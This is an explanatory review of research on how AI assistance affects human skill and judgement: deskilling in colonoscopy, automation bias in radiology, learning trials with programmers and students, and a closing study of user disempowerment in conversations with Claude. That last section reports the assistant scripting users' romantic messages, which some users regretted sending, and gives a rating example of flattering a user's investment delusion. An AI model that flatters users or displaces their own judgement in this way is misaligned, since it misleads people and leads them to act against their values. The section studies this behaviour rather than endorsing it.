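Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so it matters more whether screening misses fewer dangerous ones than whether it finds more cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the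 limit the researchers had set in advance. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%. The trial did not measure deaths.

MASAI's 29% gain in cancer detection may be near the upper end of what AI can add. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, lists gains of 13.8% in a Korean study and only 4% in a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI.

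### A fall in unassisted detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how endoscopists perform without AI after they have become used to it. Four Polish centres introduced detection software in late 2021, then switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. It covered 1,443 procedures by 19 endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

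The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, is a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Detection fell at all four centres.

Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the many other things that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 procedures in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but they could only adjust for what the clinics had recorded. More than a third of the patients had no known reason for their examination. The researchers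 also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether doctors hurried when the clinics were busier.

Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls.

The results with AI are another reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the same centres had before they introduced AI. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would explain both falls. Otherwise, doctors with an average of 28 years' experience must have become so much worse in three months that the software couldn't make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss other causes of the decline by arguing that such experienced doctors were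 unlikely to change much in so short a time, but this argument also counts against deskilling.

A change in attention is more plausible than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's green box may search less actively when the AI is off. That would still harm patients, but it would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

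van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggest that doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need without AI. The Polish study didn't measure whether anything else improved.

A comparison group of similar clinics that had not introduced AI would have shown how much detection fell without it. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish researchers said their study was designed to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

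### No significant loss in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

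| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unassisted work after AI arrived | Alternating with AI days | After AI was gone |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI, unassisted | 28.4% | 28.3% experienced, 31.9% less experienced |
| After AI, unassisted | 22.4% | 27.2% experienced, 36.3% less experienced |
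| Adjusted or modelled odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) experienced, 1.03 (0.79–1.34) less experienced |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less likely to find something after exposure to AI. Neither Norwegian group changed significantly. While using AI, the less experienced doctors' detection rate rose to 39.5%, but the experienced doctors' rate did not improve.

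The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a true loss of 2 to 5 points would fit both studies. With just over 1,000 procedures by experienced doctors in each phase, the Norwegian trial would probably have detected a six-point fall but could easily have missed a three-point one. Its evidence on less experienced doctors is weaker because they completed only 476 procedures in the last phase, out of the 688 planned for each phase, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer.

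The Polish and Norwegian studies also measured different outcomes. Norwegian doctors estimated the size of polyps by eye and did not need a laboratory to confirm that they were adenomas. More importantly, the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easy to overlook and account for part of AI's benefit. If doctors became less careful about these tiny polyps only, the change could show up only in the Polish measure. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall in Poland, which fits this explanation.

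Timing may also matter. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A habit of waiting for the AI's box might fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on it much, since it did not improve their results, in which case the trial provides little evidence about doctors who do depend on it.

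The Norwegian trial was also a before-and-after comparison. Its less experienced doctors were still learning, and by the last phase an average of two years had passed since their first colonoscopy in the study, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

Doctors who train with AI from the start might be at greater risk, like Bainbridge's second generation of plant operators, but the only direct comparison here points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined the first 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies of six newly trained endoscopists. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. With only three doctors in each group, however, this gap could easily reflect differences between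 the individual doctors rather than their training.

The Polish result is a good reason to monitor doctors who switch between working with and without AI, but it is weak evidence that experienced endoscopists lose their ability. The Norwegian trial makes a large, lasting loss less likely but does not rule out a small one.

### When would the gain outweigh the loss?

Suppose AI raises detection by 14.4 points when it is on, as in Italy, and lowers it by 6.0 points when it is off, as in Poland. If doctors use AI in a share *p* of procedures, the average change from the time before AI is:

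14.4*p* − 6.0(1 − *p*) = 20.4*p* − 6.0

This is positive when *p* is above 6.0 ÷ 20.4, or about 29%. A hospital that used AI in half its procedures would gain 4.2 points on average, and one that used it in a tenth would lose 4.0.

The calculation combines different countries, patients and systems, so it can only illustrate the trade-off. It also assumes that the loss is the same size however often doctors use AI, although a doctor who rarely uses it should have less chance to become dependent. The result depends heavily on both inputs:

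| Assumption | Change with AI on | Change with AI off | Share of use needed for a net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian gain, Polish loss | +14.4 | −6.0 | Above 29% |
| No loss when AI is off | +14.4 | 0 | Any use |
| No gain when AI is on | 0 | −6.0 | No share is enough |
| Italian comparison group had already lost 6 points | +8.4 | −6.0 | Above 42% |
| Polish figures only | −3.1 | −6.0 | No share is enough |

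The fourth row reflects an argument by Budzyń and colleagues. In trials such as the Italian one, the same doctors examine patients with and without AI during the same period. If using AI makes doctors worse at examining patients without it, the comparison group's results will be worse than they would have been before AI arrived, and the trial will overstate the benefit of AI.

The Polish centres used AI in 53% of their procedures in the second period. At that rate, the formula predicts a gain of about 5 points, but their overall detection rate fell by about 4.5 points. Either the software helped them much less than it helped the Italians, or the patients had changed. The available data are not enough to tell which.

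Even if a hospital finds more adenomas overall after introducing AI, the patients it examines without AI may be worse off than before.

### Errors made with AI switched on

To study automation bias in doctors, researchers have mostly run experiments in which they planted the errors themselves. Several of these experiments appear in a review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*

In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when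 the suggestion was wrong, but still rated only 45.5% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

The experiment shows that AI can sway radiologists' judgement, but we can't use it to estimate how often this harms patients. The fake AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and nobody's health was at stake. MASAI used a real AI system in a screening programme and found more cancers. Radiologists were supposed to examine the images before turning on the AI's marks, which probably gave some protection against being swayed, although they could see its overall risk score from the start.

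Doctors can also be misled when AI fails to mark a lesion. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among cancers that the AI missed, they typically caught 71% on their own but only 39% with the AI. Sánchez argues that AI works well in screening partly because a doctor can check a marked spot just by looking at it. Without a mark, the doctor would have to search the whole image again. Colonoscopy has the same weakness. El‐Sayed and colleagues note that many systems learned mostly from adenomas and perform worse on sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer.

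In one trial, training in AI literacy did not fully protect physicians from errors in a language model's suggestions. The 44 participants, who had all completed a 20-hour course, worked through six written cases and could consult the suggestions. For some of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the others. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

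Physicians also defer to bad advice from people. In another experiment, physicians received the same wrong advice, and it reduced their accuracy by about the same amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A hospital that replaced AI with a confident senior colleague would still have the problem, and might make it worse if the colleague were wrong more often.

### A sepsis model that few had checked

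Doctors can guard against a wrong suggestion only if they can spot it. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later check against the records of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its score for telling patients with sepsis from those without it was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

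These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of them, missed 44, and raised false alarms in about 159 other stays.

A nurse or doctor on the ward could hardly have worked this out. They see one alert at a time, and a false alarm about a sick patient can look like reasonable caution. If they recognise sepsis themselves, they may not notice that the model gave no alert. A hospital can compare alerts with diagnoses across thousands of patients. It can do this with past records before switching a system on, and repeat the check as its patients and the software change. Telling staff to use their judgement can't replace these checks, because judging individual patients doesn't reveal the error rate.

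### What a hospital owes patients when AI is unavailable

In MASAI, the software could not process 342 examinations, so those women got the standard reading without AI, which in Sweden means two radiologists. This is a good fallback if the hospital still has enough radiologists. Reading with AI took about 1.15 readings per woman, compared with 2.07 for standard reading. A programme that cut its staff to match the lower figure would face about 80% more reading per woman on a day when the AI failed. It would need spare staff, or permission to delay results, since a mammogram can usually wait a day or two.

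A hospital has less room to delay during a colonoscopy, because the patient has already taken laxatives and the endoscopist has to find the polyps while the camera is inside. The hospital owes that patient at least as good an examination as it offered before it bought the software. Missing out on an improvement may be bad luck, but a patient whose examination falls below the old standard is worse off because the hospital adopted AI, a decision the patient had no part in and that benefited others.

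To know whether it meets this standard, a hospital has to measure its doctors' performance without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend separate audits of work with and without AI, along with scheduled practice without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, a hospital would need roughly 820 unassisted procedures before AI and another 820 after, so it would usually have to combine several doctors' results. It should start recording before it installs the software, while it can still get a clean baseline.

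Doctors who practise without AI on real patients may miss adenomas. If the software helps as much as it did in Italy, about one patient in seven would have no adenoma found when a doctor using AI would have found one. If the everyday benefit is close to zero, practising without the software would make almost no difference to patients. Recorded examinations are a safer way to practise. The endoscopist can mark polyps first and then compare the result with the software's boxes. This teaches them to spot polyps, but not how to move the camera to expose the bowel.

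If a hospital's own audits find a large gap, it should tell patients and let those without urgent symptoms choose another day. A warning based only on the Polish study would be premature and could put people off an examination that prevents cancer.

El‐Sayed and colleagues expect endoscopists to remain responsible for missed polyps as long as the software only assists. This is reasonable when the doctor was careless, but less fair when a hospital has accustomed its staff to AI, kept no record of how they perform without it, and then sent them to work unaided. The doctor still controls the examination, but only the hospital could have provided practice without AI and noticed the decline in skill. Some countries, including Sweden and New Zealand, can compensate injured patients without proving who was at fault, but the hospital still needs a reason to pay for audits of unaided performance.

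## Learning with an AI assistant: trials with programmers and school students

The Polish endoscopists had learned to find polyps long before they used AI, so researchers asked whether they had lost the skill. Students and new employees who work with AI from the start may never learn to do a task without it, and may not know that anything is missing. Someone who has forgotten how to do a task, by contrast, can usually relearn it faster than a beginner and remembers roughly what competent work involves.

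Finished work can hide how little someone has learned. Suppose two junior programmers each hand in a working program, but one wrote it and the other got it from an assistant. Their manager can't tell them apart until a program fails and only one of them can find out why. To measure what people have learned, researchers have to test them without the assistant.

In trials with programmers and school students, people who had AI do the work tended to learn less than people who worked without it, while those who used it for explanations often learned as much or more. Most of the trials lasted a week or less, so they provide little evidence about skills that take years to build.

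### Anthropic's trial with 52 programmers

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The 52 participants programmed in the language Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code). Programmers use Trio to write software that can do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a website.

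The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each second while other parts of the program ran, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone could read instructions and search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution to either task if asked. All participants then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

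According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce either gap. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which was not a statistically significant difference, although four people, all in the group without AI, ran out of time on the second task.

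The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked what was wrong with a piece of code. This may be because the AI group had less practice fixing mistakes. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user, and more of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a programmer who forgot to make the program wait for a result had to work out how Trio handles waiting before the code would run.

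Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
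| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Those who understood Trio quickly may have needed only a few questions about concepts, while those who were lost may have kept asking the assistant to fix their code.

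Nobody in the trial knew Trio beforehand, so the trial measured a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, so the trial is better evidence about programmers picking up a new tool than about beginners learning to program. Participants received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to study Trio for its own sake. Many employees work under similar pressure. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm to learning from AI agents, which need even less input from the programmer than a chat assistant does.

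### An open chatbot and a guided tutor in school mathematics

Bastani and colleagues (2024) reported a larger trial, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems, then took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

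The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practice with only their books and notes, with an open chatbot as well, or with a guided tutor based on the same model, GPT-4. Each AI group's score below is the average for the books-and-notes group plus the estimated effect of that group's AI tool.

| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
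| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, a difference of 5.4 points out of 100. The tutor group did about as well as the books-and-notes group.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes the researchers' instructions to the model. For the open chatbot, they supplied the problem and told the model to help the student solve it. For the tutor, they added the correct solution and the mistakes students were likely to make, both written by teachers, and told the model never to reveal the full solution. The model had to ask for the student's own work first, then give the smallest hint possible.

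In one problem, students had to find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. A student who asked the open chatbot for the answer would usually get it. The tutor was instructed to start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. The student then had to find the slope of the original line, 2/3, and use it to work out the answer, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0.

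The trial suggests that copying answers from the open chatbot harmed students' learning more than the chatbot's mistakes did. Students most often just asked it for the answer. It was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for solutions, but students' exam losses were not noticeably larger on problems where it often made errors of reasoning. A more accurate chatbot wouldn't stop the copying, and might make it more attractive. The tutor differed from the chatbot both in withholding answers and in having the correct solutions, so the trial can't show how much each feature helped.

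The tutor prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain in learning, even though students' practice scores more than doubled. Students who had used the open chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Each exam came straight after the practice, so the trial did not test whether the chatbot group's disadvantage lasted.

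### Trials in which AI helped people learn

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) got a different result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though the evidence for this smaller gap is weaker.

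When students wrote without AI a week after the first session, those who had used it mainly for explanations kept most of their advantage. About six students had only used AI to write for them. They handed in much better essays in the first session but lost that advantage when they wrote without it.

Most students in the Middlebury trial used the full 35 minutes, with or without AI. At home, students can use AI to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, students working unsupervised finished mathematics word problems faster, then did worse on such problems in supervised tests. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored just as well in exams. The losses were concentrated among those who finished fastest.

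Time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In trials with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found that people who had used AI did worse once it was removed and were more likely to give up. However, experiments in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) suggest that AI can improve people's writing skill even though they put in less effort.

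Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other trials that had learners take the tests without AI, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of roughly 57% of the class. But many studies in this field test specially designed tutors, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when a student uses a general chatbot to meet a deadline.

The best-known evidence of lasting benefit at work comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced solved 30% more. When the assistant unexpectedly failed, agents still did better than before they had it, especially those who had followed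 its suggestions closely, apparently because they had learned from it.

Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that support agents learned because they could edit a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and use the lesson in the next case, while a student who copies a solution gets no such practice. He notes that nobody has tested this explanation directly. The tasks also differ, since an agent can reuse a good reply almost word for word but a student has to apply a method to new numbers.

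Trials with lawyers have also found gains, though not consistently among beginners. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial with about 100 law students in which those who had used AI to summarise legal sources did better at a later step without it. They may have reasoned better, or only understood those particular sources better. The researchers acknowledge on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) that breaking the work into very structured tasks may have contributed to the result. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial with patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones.

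### Evidence from surveys and from long use

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, whose jobs mainly involve handling information. Many reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI, particularly when they were confident in its abilities.

The survey can't show that these workers had become worse at thinking, because it did not test them with and without AI or follow them over time. Saving effort is also one of the reasons people use tools. The link with confidence is hard to interpret too, since people may trust AI most with easy tasks that need little thought. A survey also can't replace a test, because self-reports are only sometimes accurate. In Anthropic's trial, the group without AI reported learning more and had learned more, but the Turkish students misjudged their own learning.

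*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher, and his team studied accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Unlike the programmers who had never learned Trio, the accountants had lost skills they once had, and their finished accounts would not have shown this while the system worked.

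The accountants' experience makes long-term deskilling plausible for AI users but doesn't establish how common it will be. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that AI companies' usage data show people applying expertise they already have, but not whether they are developing more. Fan proposes linking these data, with users' consent, to tests of what people can do unaided.

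### Which skills does a person need to keep?

People can reasonably give up a skill, as an accountant might forget long division, if they can still tell when the software's answer is absurd. In arithmetic, a rough estimate is often enough. Someone who knows that 300 times 50 is 15,000 will notice if a calculator shows 1,497.6 for 312 times 48.

Bastani and colleagues argue that chatbots are different because they replace a much wider range of intellectual work and make mistakes unpredictably. The second reason gets weaker as chatbots become more accurate, but it doesn't disappear, because a person who sees few errors gets little practice at spotting them.

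A person needs to keep a skill if serious errors are likely to go unnoticed without it. Shen and Tamkin consider it less important for programmers to remember the exact form of a command than to understand a program's design, read code and diagnose faults. If automated tests reliably catch a kind of fault, programmers have less need to catch it themselves, but someone still has to know whether the tests cover what the program is supposed to do.

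It is less clear whether people can learn to check work without first learning to produce it. The programmers who wrote Trio code without AI probably learned to debug by making mistakes, which suggests that people need to produce work before they can check it. Yet the two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it about that code scored 86%. Two people are too few to settle the question, but a trial could settle it by randomly assigning programmers to write code or to study AI-written code for the same length of time. The answer matters even more when people supervise AI agents that write whole programs.

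### Managers' practical and moral judgement

Tests are harder to design for work without a correct answer. Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues discuss such work in a 2026 article in the *Academy of Management Review*, summarised in the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026). They focus on "managerial phronesis", the practical wisdom that managers develop through experience, reflection and dealing with people. It includes moral insight and knowing how to get things done.

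A manager may have to decide whether to discipline an employee whose work has suffered since a death in the family. An AI assistant can draft a fair-sounding letter in seconds. But a manager who sends it without talking to the employee may never learn that the employee was too ashamed to ask for leave, and will be no better prepared for the next such case. Lindebaum and colleagues call the gradual loss of skills such as judging these cases "epistemic de-skilling". They think it is most likely when managers are under intense time pressure and use AI as a shortcut.

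They also describe the opposite process, "epistemic up-skilling", in which managers use AI to challenge their assumptions and test their reasoning. They expect this mainly among managers who know they will have to justify their decisions. AI systems often can't properly explain their answers, so an accountable manager has to work out the missing reasons.

This is a theoretical model, and the half about up-skilling is less convincing. A chatbot will write a fluent justification for almost any decision, so a manager could pass one on without noticing that anything was missing. Accountability would help more if a superior asked what the manager had learned from the people involved, which is harder to make up. Experience doesn't guarantee wisdom, and a manager who has treated staff unfairly for 20 years might learn something from a chatbot's objections.

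### Who bears the cost if juniors never learn?

Cline (2026) explains that junior lawyers traditionally learn by drafting memos and revising them after a senior lawyer marks them up. If AI writes the draft, the firm saves money, the client may get a lower bill, and the junior may not mind, at least at first. The problem appears years later, when the firm needs experienced lawyers who can find the flaw in a persuasive draft. Cline argues that rules about responsibility can't solve this problem, because making a lawyer answerable for an AI's mistakes doesn't give that lawyer the ability to find them.

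Employers have a reason to leave training to someone else, because a junior they train can take a job with a competitor. If enough firms do this, the profession has too few people who can check its work, and clients who had no say are among those harmed.

Juniors are partly responsible for their own learning, but employers set the deadlines. In Anthropic's trial, the people who asked the assistant only about concepts took 22 minutes, compared with 19.5 for those who had it write everything. If that difference held in ordinary work, juniors who worked in the way that helps them learn would take about 13% longer. An employer that refuses them this time and then blames a junior for missing an error in AI-written work is punishing them for lacking a skill it gave them no chance to learn.

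Schools have a stronger duty than employers to protect learning, because learning is their main purpose and children are less able than adults to judge what they are giving up. The Turkish students who used the open chatbot did not realize that they had learned less, so schools can't rely on students to complain and have to test them without AI.

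## Advice from chat assistants: measuring when it displaces a person's judgement

A school can test what its students have learned by having them work without AI, but nobody can set such a test for a woman deciding whether to leave her husband, because the right answer depends partly on what she cares about. People often ask chat assistants questions like hers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, users asked its assistant Claude what they should do in their own lives, mostly about health, careers, relationships and money.

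Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant's judgement was replacing the user's own. They rated the potential for this as severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated the flagged conversations higher than average, so a company that trains its models to win users' approval may make the problem worse. The study can't show how many users came to harm, and no outside group appears to have repeated it.

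### What it means to lose one's judgement

Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call situational disempowerment, the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or she might know about the species, but the conversation might lead her, without her noticing, to rank economic needs above the environment. Or she might know the facts and what she values but, short of time, submit a public comment drafted by the assistant that misstates her position. The assistant could also mislead her into opposing the development when the site really is degraded scrubland.

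The definition concerns what happens to a person's beliefs, values and actions, so deferring to someone else is not disempowering in itself. Children defer to their parents, and patients to their doctors, often with good results. Losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the facts, sense what matters to them or act on what matters. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and so is not disempowered. But a man who can no longer decide without an assistant whether to apologise to his sister may well be.

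"Authentic" is the hardest word in the definition to apply, because people also change their minds in conversation for good reasons. If an assistant persuades the woman that local jobs matter more than she had thought, an observer would struggle to tell whether it distorted her values or helped her discover them. Sharma and colleagues chose their three categories because each can lead people to do things they later regret. Regret is a useful but imperfect sign, since people can also regret sound decisions or be content with bad ones.

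### How the researchers rated the conversations

A transcript rarely shows what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how she understands her illness. The potential for disempowerment is always there, but it becomes actual only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers her own interests.

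The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool that lets AI models analyse conversations without any person reading them. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgements and actions, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. It also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user's regret. Finally, it summarised the behaviour in each conversation, and Clio grouped similar summaries and described each group.

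The rating model's instructions include examples of the levels. If a user fears that headaches mean a brain tumour, and the assistant explains that other causes are more common and strongly recommends seeing a doctor, the potential to distort beliefs is "none". If a user who thinks the phases of the moon predict the price of Bitcoin wants to invest his life savings, and the assistant calls his track record impressive, the potential is "severe". Higher stakes and repeated agreement raise the rating, while pushback from the user lowers it. Role-play isn't counted if the user knows it is role-play.

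Opus also rated four "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the assistant appeared in about 1 in 1,200, and severe dependence on it for daily life in about 1 in 2,500. The rarest factor was "authority projection", in which users treated the assistant as a superior, sometimes calling it "Master" and asking its permission to eat or sleep. It appeared in about 1 in 3,900 conversations.

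The potential for disempowerment mostly rose with each factor, but the same model rated both the potential and the factors from the same transcript, and the categories overlap. A user who writes that he trusts only the assistant's moral guidance would probably score high on both authority projection and value judgements because of that one sentence.

### How often the potential was severe

Anthropic published approximate rates for each level. The last column converts the severe rates into numbers of conversations.

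| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 7,700 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1,700 |

The rows can't be added together because one conversation may appear in several of them. The figures also count conversations rather than people. Severe cases most often involved beliefs, while moderate cases most often involved actions. It seems fairly common for people to hand over a few important decisions and rare for them to hand over most of their lives.

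To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare with the model's. Opus chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because if each level were equally common, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level 75% of the time. A one-level difference also matters a great deal, since moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe.

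Rare events are also easy to overcount. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for beliefs, roughly 1% of those it read. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of harmless conversations, its mistakes alone could account for almost the whole figure. A sample of 50 cannot rule this out, because a model that made no such mistake in 50 attempts could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%. A separate test found errors in the other direction, with the first screening discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. The severe rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

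Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets following advice may never tell the assistant. This is plausible, but they had only a few confirmed examples to check these ratings against, so they may have counted some cases by mistake.

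### Messages that people wished they had not sent

The potential for disempowerment was concentrated in personal topics. It was moderate or severe in roughly 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use.

In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages, often over 50 to 100 exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, told users how many hours to wait before sending, and estimated the chance of success. They sent the text with few or no changes and came back for the next instruction.

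Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 such cases, in which users wrote to partners, former partners or relatives and often felt at once that the words were not theirs. The group's description includes phrases such as "It wasn't me", which illustrate what users wrote but are not exact quotations. Some of the messages led to arguments, rejection or a blocked number.

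People have always asked friends for help writing messages, and a shy person may express himself better with help. What matters is whether he would stand by the message. An assistant can help by first asking what he wants the other person to know. This takes a minute, and the substance of the message still comes from him.

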